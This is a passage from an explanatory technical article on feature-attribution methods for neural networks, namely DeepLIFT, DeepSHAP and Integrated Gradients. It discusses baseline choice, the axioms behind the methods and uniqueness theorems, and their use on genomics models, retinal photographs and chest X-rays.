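| Input times gradient | Scores jumped at a threshold; sometimes missed TAL1 for the both-motifs question |
| Integrated Gradients | Sometimes missed TAL1 for the both-motifs question |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale in all layers | Sometimes missed TAL1 for the both-motifs question |
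| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in all layers | Noisier than the mixture of rules |

This jump is a practical example of the ReLU(x − 10) problem. The two gradient products rose suddenly once a match reached a certain strength and changed little for stronger matches, so a weak match could score far too high. One such weak match was CAGTTG, which occurred in one sequence by chance and differs from TAL1's CAGATG by one base.

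The best results came from using Rescale in the two convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the final, fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the convolutional units act as motif detectors. A detector that doesn't fire has probably received only noise, which Rescale suppresses. The final layer combines the evidence from both motifs, and cancellation matters there.

The simulation is fair evidence for the rules, because all the methods used the same baseline. But the labels depended only on the planted motifs, and *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, a study of RNA splicing, argues that such synthetic data may not represent a real task. *inMOTIFin* (2025), a program that generates artificial regulatory sequences, illustrates a useful cross-check by inserting GATA motifs, TAL motifs or both into 1,000 background sequences. Researchers can then measure directly how much each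 insertion changes a network's output.

### Erasing part of a digit

Shrikumar and colleagues also tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. To turn an 8 into a 3, they scored every pixel for both classes, subtracted the "3" score from the "8" score, and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of them, or 20% of the image. They did this for 1,000 images and measured how far the network's log-odds, the difference between the two logits, moved towards the new class.

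Using RevealCancel in all layers worked best. Using Rescale in some layers made the results worse, whereas it had improved them on DNA, so the right mixture of rules depends on the network. Integrated Gradients did about as well as input times gradient, which suggests that saturation and thresholds matter little on these images. The test provides no evidence about the choice of baseline, because erased pixels turn black and black was also the baseline.

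### One average sequence or many shuffled ones

Black is an obvious baseline for MNIST because it is the background, but DNA has no background letter, so the DeepLIFT paper tries two other references. The first sets every position to the background frequencies of A, C, G and T, which are (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) in the simulation. No real molecule contains such a mixture. The second shuffles the input sequence, which keeps its letters but breaks up its motifs, and averages the scores over several shuffled copies.

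These baselines can give different attributions for the same prediction. If a network predicts binding only because a sequence is rich in G and C, every shuffled copy has the same G and C content and gets the same prediction, so the contributions add up to zero. With background frequencies as the reference, the G's and C's get credit for the prediction. Shuffled references therefore suit a researcher looking for motifs, but they may hide effects of base composition that matter to someone who wants to know everything that raised the prediction.

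Most studies use dinucleotide shuffling, which also preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. In human DNA, a C followed by a G is much rarer than expected from the frequencies of the two letters, so an ordinary shuffle would create too many such pairs.

Using a single shuffled copy as the reference leaves gaps in the contributions. Wherever the copy happens to have the same letter as the original, every Δ at that position is zero, and so is the contribution. With the simulation's letter frequencies, this happens at about 26% of positions (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3²). *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* (2026) uses the same property to give masked stretches of a sequence zero contribution, by copying them unchanged into all ten references.

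Papers differ in the reference they use. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* (2025) and *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (2026) average over 20 dinucleotide shuffles, while *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* (2025) averages over 100. *EssTFNet* (2026) still uses letter frequencies, and *BaGGLS* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients to DNA, uses an all-zero baseline "for simplicity". A review, *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), finds no consensus or established guideline on the choice of baseline.

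### DeepSHAP

Averaging DeepLIFT over many references is now usually called DeepSHAP. The name goes back to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which obtains the multipliers of a network's simple components from their Shapley values and combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule. According to Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, that version compared the input with a single average baseline. They argue for comparing it with each baseline separately and averaging the results:

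φ(x) = (1/n) · [φ(x, b₁) + … + φ(x, bₙ)]

When the model is not linear, averaging the contributions over several baselines can give a different result from computing one contribution against the average baseline. Take ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12, with baselines of 0 and 20. The contributions of x are 2 − 0 = 2 and 2 − 10 = −8, which average −3. Against the average baseline of 10, the contribution is 2 − 0 = 2, which has the opposite sign. The same objection applies to the letter-frequency reference, which is the average of many random sequences.

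Chen and colleagues also show that the choice of baselines changes which features appear important. They explained a network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. His age and sex had a large effect when the baselines came from the general population. When he was compared only with other older men, his sex had no effect, his age had less, and physical activity mattered much more. They extend the method to chains of models that mix neural networks, linear models and decision trees.

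Using more references reduces the random variation from shuffling but doesn't make the scores exact. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies both DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased estimates of Shapley values, because their rules approximate each layer separately.

Faulty software can add a larger error. DeepLIFT must replace the backward pass of every nonlinear operation. In *Tangermeme*, which describes a genomics toolkit, Schreiber (2026) found that common implementations fail without warning when a network contains an operation missing from their supported list or uses the same operation twice. Checking completeness exposes the fault, because correct scores satisfy it to within a small rounding error.

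### Gradients that point away from real DNA

The four numbers that encode a DNA letter always add up to 1. A network is trained only on such inputs, so its behaviour on other inputs is arbitrary. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) shows that this adds noise to gradients and proposes subtracting the mean of the four gradient entries at each position to correct it.

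Whether the noise reaches the scores depends on the baseline. Suppose a linear model has the rates 5, 4, 4 and 3 for A, C, G and T at some position. Subtracting 4 from each rate and adding 4 to the model's constant gives the same prediction for every real sequence. If the letter is a T, its contribution is as follows:

| Baseline at this position | Rates 5, 4, 4, 3 | Rates 1, 0, 0, −1 |
|---|---|---|
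| All zeros | 3 | −1 |
| Letter frequencies | −1 | −1 |
| G, from a shuffled copy | −1 | −1 |

T lowers the output more than any other letter would, but it can appear to raise the output when the baseline is all zeros. The other two baselines add up to 1, as the input does, so anything added equally to all four rates cancels. This works only if the analyst adds up all four scores instead of keeping only the score of the letter present. *Not Just a Black Box* used an all-zeros reference but already included a version of this correction, which subtracts the mean from the first layer's weights.

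The noise was common in the networks that Majdandzic and colleagues trained. At about 5–15% of positions, the gradient pointed more than 60 degrees away from the surface on which real sequences lie, and at 20–40% it pointed more than 30 degrees away. On artificial sequences with known motifs, the correction consistently improved saliency maps, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and expected gradients. The researchers measured the improvement either with the four scores at each position kept separate or with only the score of the letter present, which may be why expected gradients improved despite their shuffled references.

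The evidence on real DNA is weaker. The corrected maps show cleaner motifs, but for several networks Majdandzic and colleagues chose the sequences they illustrated partly because the improvement was compelling. They also say the correction is often subtle and doesn't remove other kinds of noise. Still, there is little reason to leave it out, since it takes one line of code and they rarely saw it make a map look worse.

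### Blank DNA is not neutral

Sequence databases use the letter N for an unknown base, so a string of N's might seem a natural baseline. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, tested what networks predict for it. They trained two DNA language models to recognise the binding sites of individual proteins in windows of 512 letters. The average predicted probabilities for five proteins appear below, with the total that contributions would have to add up to against each kind of baseline:

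| Protein | Real sites | All N | Random letters | Total against N | Total against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.797 | 0.596 | 0.303 | 0.201 | 0.494 |
| GATA1 | 0.950 | 0.060 | 0.718 | 0.890 | 0.232 |
| MAX | 0.873 | 0.032 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.012 |
| TBP | 0.745 | 0.187 | 0.983 | 0.558 | −0.238 |
| SP1 | 0.917 | 0.200 | 0.946 | 0.717 | −0.029 |

Neither a blank sequence nor random letters is a neutral baseline for all five proteins. The network classifies a blank sequence as a CTCF binding site. For MAX, the contributions add up to 0.841 against the blank sequence and to almost zero against random letters.

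Attribution scores may miss a known motif because the network can classify the sequences without it. Using Integrated Gradients, Han and Kim measured how much of the known motif lay within the highest-scoring window of the same length. The average was 59% for CTCF and 50% for GATA1, but about 1% for TBP and SP1, no better than chance. The networks still classified the sequences of all five proteins well. For TBP and SP1, a simple model that only counts short DNA subsequences did almost as well as the full network, so classifying those sequences hardly required the motif.

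### When the reference breaks the biology

Shuffling causes a different problem when a model has inputs besides the DNA sequence. Dixon-Luinenburg, Bajwa and colleagues (2026), in *Epigenetic conditioning improves sequence-based modeling of gene regulation across cell types*, built a network that also takes methylation as input, a chemical mark found mostly where a C precedes a G. Their 20 dinucleotide shuffles preserved the number of these pairs but moved them, so the marks no longer matched the sequence. The methylation scores were noisy, with spikes that were probably spurious.

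They solved this by using two baselines. For the letters, they shuffled the sequence and carried the methylation levels over to the pairs' new positions. For methylation, they kept the sequence fixed and set every site to 0.95, a level typical of inactive DNA. The resulting scores looked clean, but this is only modest evidence of accuracy because there was no known answer to compare them with.

Rochefort-Boulanger, Scicluna and colleagues (2026) compared seven DeepLIFT baselines more systematically in *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction*. Their networks use 229,986 single-letter variants to assign a person to one of 24 populations. For each baseline, they computed DeepLIFT scores, scrambled the variants in order of score and measured how quickly accuracy fell. The area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.039 for a baseline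 of average values, 0.040 for a set of 96 real people, 0.049 for the standard reference genome and 0.055 for 96 artificial people with uniformly random variants.

The unrealistic random people made the worst baseline. But the single average did as well as the 96 real people, so the error that Chen and colleagues warn of seems to matter little here. The average wasn't neutral, though, since most of the networks assigned it to the Puerto Rican population. Each single baseline also did best when the test replaced variants with that baseline's own values, so this kind of test can favour the baseline whose values it uses.

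### From scores to motifs

To turn scores for single letters into motifs, researchers usually collect short, high-scoring stretches from thousands of sequences and group similar ones with a program such as TF-MoDISco. The resulting motifs describe the network, and two networks trained to predict the same thing can give different motifs. Schreiber compared two networks that predict the binding of the protein MYC. One network's predictions depended almost entirely on the MYC motif, while the other's depended on many motifs linked to whether DNA is accessible.

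A letter's score also doesn't give the effect of mutating it. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* (2023) points out that completeness constrains only the total change in output between the input and a distant baseline, which can't simply be broken down into the effects of single mutations. A researcher who wants to know whether one changed letter causes a disease should make that change in the input and run the network again.

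## Integrated Gradients on retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. According to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, about 589 million people had diabetes in 2024 and roughly 30% of people with diabetes have retinopathy, more than the world's ophthalmologists can screen. Doctors grade the disease by looking for lesions, such as tiny haemorrhages, in a photograph of the back of the eye. A deep network from 2016 also grades the disease from these photographs, and Sundararajan and colleagues used it to try out Integrated Gradients (IG), the method they introduced in 2017.

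"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" explained a network's grade for one retinal photograph, using a black image as the baseline. Most of the attribution fell on a few pixels that seemed to belong to lesions. Attributions were positive at the edge of a lesion and negative in its interior, and the paper concluded from this that the network focuses on the boundary.

### Averaging the gradient from black to full brightness

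With a black baseline, IG raises the photograph's brightness from black to normal in steps and runs a backward pass at each step to compute the gradient for every pixel. It then averages each pixel's gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and in the baseline. A pixel whose effect has saturated at full brightness can still get credit, because its gradient may have been large at a dimmer level.

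The formula comes from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the total change in a function is the integral of its rate of change. Let x be the photograph, x′ the baseline and F the network's score. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph. Let g(α) be the score at that point. Then

F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα

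Each feature i moves at the constant speed x_i − x′_i, so the chain rule gives

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Putting the second equation into the first and integrating term by term gives

F(x) − F(x′) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The term for feature i is its Integrated Gradients attribution. Completeness follows directly from the equation, which sets the change in score equal to the sum of the attributions.

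A ReLU has no derivative at its corner, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to networks. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that continuity and a derivative almost everywhere were enough. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that they are not. Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness when the score changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input and the gradient exists at almost every point of the path.

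Ordinary ReLU networks meet the first condition but can fail the second. The maximum of x1 and x2 has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two inputs are equal along it. Software still returns an answer, but that answer depends on how the code is written. If the code computes the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 and treats the slope of a ReLU at its corner as 0, x2 gets all the credit. Swapping the two inputs in the code gives all the credit to x1.

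Exact ties are rare, but near-ties also cause trouble. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions for the maximum of two inputs are (1, 0) at (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that IG can be this sensitive to small changes in the input when a network contains ReLU or maximum operations. They also derive a limit on how fast the attributions can change for networks whose gradient changes smoothly.

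### The number of steps

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂F/∂x_i at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1, …, m

For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from earlier, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is 0.5 · (2 − 0) = 1, which equals the change in the output. Using only the gradient at x = 2 would have given 0.

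The sum only approaches this value. With 5 steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the gradient is 1 at the first two, so the attribution is 2 · 2/5 = 0.8. The table takes the gradient at the corner as 0:

| Steps | Points with gradient 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 24 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 149 | 0.993 |

Part of this error comes from evaluating the gradient at the far end of each step. Evaluating it at the midpoint gives exactly 1 here for any even number of steps.

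Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise adding up the attributions, comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′), and using more steps if the two differ. Even 300 steps take 300 backward passes, far fewer than the forward passes needed to test the effect of changing each value in a photograph separately.

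This check takes little compute and is worth doing, but it covers only the total. Errors in individual pixels can cancel, so a map can pass with the wrong pixels highlighted. The check also can't detect a poor baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline. If the baseline for f is 1 instead of 0, the path from 1 to 2 lies entirely on the flat part and the attribution is 0, which is correct because f(2) − f(1) = 0. With a baseline of −1, the attribution is 2.

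### The axioms

With no correct map to compare against, Sundararajan and colleagues considered testing methods by altering the pixels with high scores, but if the network's score then behaves oddly, the fault could lie with the attribution method, the network or the unnatural altered image. They couldn't find a test that separated these causes. They therefore listed properties that a good method should have, which they called axioms, and looked for a method with all of them. Besides completeness, they used five:

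- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Linearity: if a network computes a·f₁ + b·f₂, its attributions are a times those of f₁ plus b times those of f₂.
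- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity when a function saturates. DeepLIFT passes that test but fails implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

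f and g both return 0 whenever x1 is below 1 and compute the same thing above that, so they are the same function. At (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, since the score rises above 0 halfway along the path and has a gradient of (1, −1) from there. A user who wants to know about the function has no reason to prefer either of DeepLIFT's answers. The two methods are still closely related. Sarpong and Commey note that Rescale converges to IG when it works in very small increments.

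Medical systems often average the scores of several networks, which makes linearity easy to justify. When the AI safety organisation Apollo Research defended IG in *Interpretability*, a commenter doubted that completeness was worth wanting and saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. One of the authors replied that numbers without some such constraint hardly count as attributions. The commenter's second point applies to retinal photographs, because IG gives the gradient at an almost black photograph the same weight as the gradient at the real one, and networks don't normally train on almost black photographs.

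### Paths other than the straight line

Nothing in the derivation requires the route from baseline to input to be straight. Along any smooth curve γ, the attributions

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (γ(α)) · γ_i′(α) dα

also add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. They all satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, dummy and linearity, as long as the path doesn't depend on the network.

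Lerma and Lucas illustrate the effect of the path with the function x1·x2 and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The attribution of x1 is the area of the unit square below the path, and that of x2 is the area above it. The straight line gives 1/2 to each. The curve x2 = x1² gives 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2. The path along the bottom of the square and then up the right side gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2. The Shapley value averages the attributions from this last path and its mirror image. With more features, it averages the attributions from one path for every order of switching the features on.

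Researchers have tried other paths on photographs. Some paths gradually remove a blur from the image instead of brightening it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) chooses its path step by step to reduce noise. It still treats symmetric features equally, but its path depends on the network, so f₁, f₂ and their sum can each get a different path, in which case linearity generally fails.

### The first uniqueness argument

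The original argument for IG over all other attribution methods was that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, dummy and linearity, and that IG, which uses a straight-line path, is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

Sundararajan and colleagues borrowed the first step from economics. Suppose several towns share a water system, and F is the cost of meeting their demands. Dividing the bill among the towns is the same kind of problem as dividing a network's score among its inputs, with zero demand as the baseline. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley described the straight-line method for such problems in 1974. Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that every cost-sharing method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy is a path method or an average of path methods.

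Lundstrom and colleagues object that a network's score does not behave like a cost. Friedman's theorem assumes that the cost starts at zero, changes smoothly and never falls when demand rises, and that nobody gets a negative share. A network's score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and it may not change smoothly if the network uses ReLUs. Attributions can also be negative.

The last difference makes the first step false. Friedman considered only monotone paths, on which no feature turns back. For a cost that never falls as its inputs rise, these paths always give shares of zero or more. Other paths can give negative shares. For the function x1·x2, suppose a path starts at (0, 0), goes once round the unit square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and then follows the bottom and right sides to (1, 1). The attributions are −1 for x1 and 2 for x2. They add up to 1, and this path method also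 satisfies the other axioms of the first step. But raising x1 never lowers x1·x2 anywhere in the square, so no average of monotone paths could give x1 an attribution of −1. Economics excludes such a path by banning negative shares, but attribution can't use that ban.

Two uniqueness claims from 2020 relied on the same results from economics and fail for the same reason. Lundstrom and colleagues did not determine whether a method could satisfy the axioms without being an average of path methods of any kind.

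Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the second step. Symmetry restricts the path only for features that have the same starting value and the same final value. In the retinal example every pixel starts at 0, so the axiom requires only pixels of equal final brightness to change together, and the others can follow a curve. They built a curved path that meets the definition, but they call it artificial and would keep the straight line unless another path were justified.

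### The repaired theorems

To repair the first step, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual values. This excludes the trip round the square. The methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and the new axiom are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. They prove this by adding a linear function steep enough to make the score non-decreasing, applying Friedman's theorem, and then subtracting the linear part.

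The Shapley value is one of these averages, so the result doesn't single out IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four ways to do that:

| Requirements | IG is the only |
|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | Single monotone path method |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality | Baseline method |
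| Completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity | Baseline method, for smooth functions |
| A rule for products of powers, and continuity | Baseline method, for smooth functions |

("Smooth" here means that the function equals its Taylor series near every point.)

Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change its attribution. This property closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. Rescaling the features can turn any baseline into (0, …, 0) and any input that differs from it in every feature into (1, …, 1), so the path must have the same shape for every such pair. Every feature then goes from 0 to 1, so symmetry requires the path to be a straight line.

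Proportionality applies when the score depends only on the sum of the features, for example when a return depends only on the total invested. Each feature then gets a share proportional to its amount. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this seems more natural for investors than for the inputs of a network.

Symmetric monotonicity requires that if a score responds to one feature no more strongly than to another everywhere between baseline and input, the first feature's attribution per unit of change must be no larger than the second's. The same requirement applies when the two features belong to different networks. For ReLU networks, the result requires either adding non-decreasing positivity or using a version of the axiom that doesn't rely on derivatives.

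The rule for products concerns functions such as x1³·x2. At (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives x1 three quarters of the output because x1 contributes three of the four factors. The Shapley value gives half to each feature, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call naive here. But someone who regards both features as equally indispensable, because the product is 0 without either, may well prefer the equal split. The continuity requirement extends the rule from such products to other smooth functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also show that IG on a ReLU network is the limit of IG on smoothed copies of it, as long as the path avoids the network's corners almost everywhere.

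Apollo Research has proposed another requirement for the hidden layers of a network, where the choice of coordinates is largely arbitrary. If the coordinates are rotated so that one axis points from the baseline to the actual values, that axis should receive all the attribution. Only the straight path meets this requirement for every function, because a curved path would also move along the other axes. The argument relies on Friedman's theorem for the standard axioms, so it also requires non-decreasing positivity or a similar condition.

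Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best method exists, since economists have proved that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. That seems a fair reading of the theorems, which give good reasons to choose IG if a user accepts the less familiar axioms. The familiar axioms alone don't determine which method to choose.

### The baseline is outside the axioms

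All these theorems describe how to divide F(x) − F(x′) once someone has chosen the baseline x′. IG satisfies the axioms whether x′ is a black image, a white image or a photograph of a healthy eye. Under affine scale invariance, a change from Fahrenheit to Celsius converts the baseline along with the input, so a baseline of 0°F becomes −17.8°C. An analyst who uses 0°C instead has chosen a different baseline and may get different attributions without violating any axiom.

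The choice of baseline affects how we read the lesions in a retinal photograph. Suppose a simple detector of dark spots scores a spot by subtracting its brightness from that of its surroundings. If the spot has a brightness of 0.2 and the surroundings 0.6, the score is 0.4.

| Baseline | Surroundings | Spot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black everywhere | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Brightness 0.6 everywhere | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

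With a black baseline, the spot gets negative attribution because it is brighter than black and brightness inside the spot lowers the score. With an evenly bright retina as the baseline, the attribution is positive and falls entirely on the spot. Sundararajan and colleagues' map had the pattern of the first row, negative inside the lesion and positive around it. If the lesion was dark, the map can't show whether the network was responding to the lesion's boundary, as they concluded, or to the contrast between the whole lesion and its surroundings.

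They do advise, separately from the axioms, that the baseline should have a score near zero and contain no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because someone could invisibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect the microscope. A black image meets both conditions but, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out, gives black pixels no credit even when they matter. Averaging IG over a distribution of baselines still leaves the user to choose the distribution, since Lundstrom and colleagues prove that any distribution satisfies similar axioms. Apollo Research concedes that it has no principled way to choose a baseline.

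### A test with ophthalmologists

*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such maps help doctors. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* lists them as five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one retina fellow. They read photographs under three conditions: without help, with the network's predicted grades, and with the grades plus an IG heatmap.

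Without help, the doctors detected 79% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, according to Ophthalmology 360. This rose to 88% with the grades and 89% with the grades and heatmap. Specificity, the share of people without such disease whom the doctors correctly cleared, stayed high in all three conditions. Most of the improvement in detection came from the grades. Only the comparison between the second and third conditions isolates the effect of IG, and in most cases the heatmap added nothing.

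In the heatmap condition, accuracy rose for patients with retinopathy but fell for patients without it. One plausible reason for the fall is that a heatmap of a healthy eye still highlights something. IG distributes the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's over the pixels, and software usually rescales the colours so that the largest values stand out, however small they are. A doctor who sees a bright patch may then look for a lesion that isn't there.

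The network's help made the doctors more confident but slower. Grading times fell during the study, most sharply in the heatmap condition, so some of the delay came from unfamiliarity. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*, retina specialists working without help were 62.3% accurate, not significantly better than the network. With help, they outperformed it, while general ophthalmologists only matched it.

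The study measured the doctors' performance, so it can't show whether the heatmaps were faithful to the network. Doctors could be misled by a faithful map of a wrong prediction, or helped by an unfaithful map that happened to mark lesions.

### Finding disease on chest X-rays

Researchers can also test a medical heatmap by comparing it with regions that experts have outlined. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, did this for seven methods, including IG, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM. They trained groups of 30 networks to recognise ten findings on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined the findings to provide the correct answers, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them as a human benchmark.

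The researchers turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold. They then measured its overlap with the correct region by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. They also used a more lenient measure, the hit rate, which was how often the map's highest pixel fell inside the correct region. They included only X-rays on which the network had correctly recognised the finding, so that wrong predictions would not count against the heatmaps.

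All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but on average its overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. For lung lesions its overlap was 76.2% lower. It did better than the radiologists on two findings when measured by overlap, but on none when measured by hit rate. The maps could be poor even when the networks classified well. The networks scored 0.969 out of 1 at recognising support devices, such as pacemakers, but the map's highest pixel fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

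Grad-CAM lagged furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes. Retinal lesions are often tiny, but the result for small findings may not carry over to IG, because IG scores every pixel, whereas Grad-CAM makes coarse maps from a late layer of the network.

Overlap can also be an unfair measure for IG. Suppose a round lesion has a radius of 10 pixels and a map gives positive values only to a ring 2 pixels wide just inside its edge. The ring covers 36% of the lesion, so the overlap is 0.36 even if the network does rely on the edge. The hit rate would count the same map as a success. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor localisation could come from the network as well as from the method, since a network can recognise a finding from something elsewhere on the X-ray. Their results are still strong evidence against using a heatmap to tell a doctor where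 the disease is.

The 2020 review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes expressive gradients, a method intended to improve the maps for macular degeneration, another eye disease. The method combines IG at the input with maps from deeper layers and highlighted the relevant regions better than IG or guided backpropagation.

IG may be more useful to the people who build a network than to those who read its diagnoses. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts molecular activity, several atoms got identical attributions although their neighbours were different. The cause was a flaw in the network's design, which kept information about neighbouring atoms from mixing properly. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025) also use IG, along with Grad-CAM, to examine whether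 retinal networks grade by the same criteria as human professionals. They note that nobody had investigated this after a decade of such networks.

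## Four methods and three baselines on the minimum of two numbers

The minimum of two numbers is one of the simplest functions on which the main attribution methods disagree. Suppose a workshop builds each bicycle from one frame and one pair of wheels. With x1 frames and x2 pairs of wheels, it can build min(x1, x2) bicycles, so one frame and three pairs of wheels are enough for only one bicycle. How much of that bicycle is due to the frame, and how much to the wheels?

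A network with a single ReLU can compute the minimum:

min(x1, x2) = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The ReLU counts the surplus frames, and the network subtracts them from the total. At (1, 3) there is no surplus, so the output is 1 − ReLU(−2) = 1. The attributions to (x1, x2) at this input, for three baselines, are:

| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) | Baseline (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
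| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (½, ½) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Shapley value | (½, ½) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Input times gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Change in output from the baseline | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Input times gradient gives the same answer in every column because its baseline is always (0, 0). The gradient at (1, 3) is (1, 0), since one more frame would make another bicycle but one more pair of wheels would not. The attributions are therefore 1·1 = 1 for frames and 3·0 = 0 for pairs of wheels.

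### Starting from an empty workshop

The baseline (0, 0) is an empty workshop, so the attributions divide the credit for going from no bicycles to one. IG increases both stocks together, in a ratio of one to three. Frames are the scarcer part along the whole path, so the average gradient is (1, 0) and the frame gets all the credit.

Let s be the slope that Rescale assigns to the ReLU. The chain rule then gives x1 a multiplier of 1 − s and x2 a multiplier of s. As the stocks go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the ReLU's input changes from 0 to −2 and its output stays at 0, so s = 0. The contributions are 1·(1 − 0) = 1 for x1 and 3·0 = 0 for x2.

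The Shapley value averages each part's contribution over the two orders in which the frame and wheels can be added. The part added second completes the bicycle and gets 1, while the part added first gets 0. Each part comes second in one of the two orders, so each averages ½.

RevealCancel reaches the same split by separating the two terms inside the ReLU, +1 from the frame and −3 from the wheels:

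- effect of the positive term: ½[ReLU(1) − ReLU(0)] + ½[ReLU(−2) − ReLU(−3)] = ½
- effect of the negative term: ½[ReLU(−3) − ReLU(0)] + ½[ReLU(−2) − ReLU(1)] = −½

The network subtracts the ReLU's output, so the frame's attribution is 1 − ½ = ½ and the wheels' attribution is 0 + ½ = ½.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* calls the answer (1, 0) misleading because it hides that the output depends on both inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function at the same input and find preferring either answer "somewhat subjective". They seem to be right. A manager deciding what to order next needs to know that frames are the bottleneck, while two suppliers dividing the price of the bicycle have a good case for equal shares. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed, since the answer depends on which axioms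 one prefers. Methods commonly disagree on real models too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Starting with some of the parts

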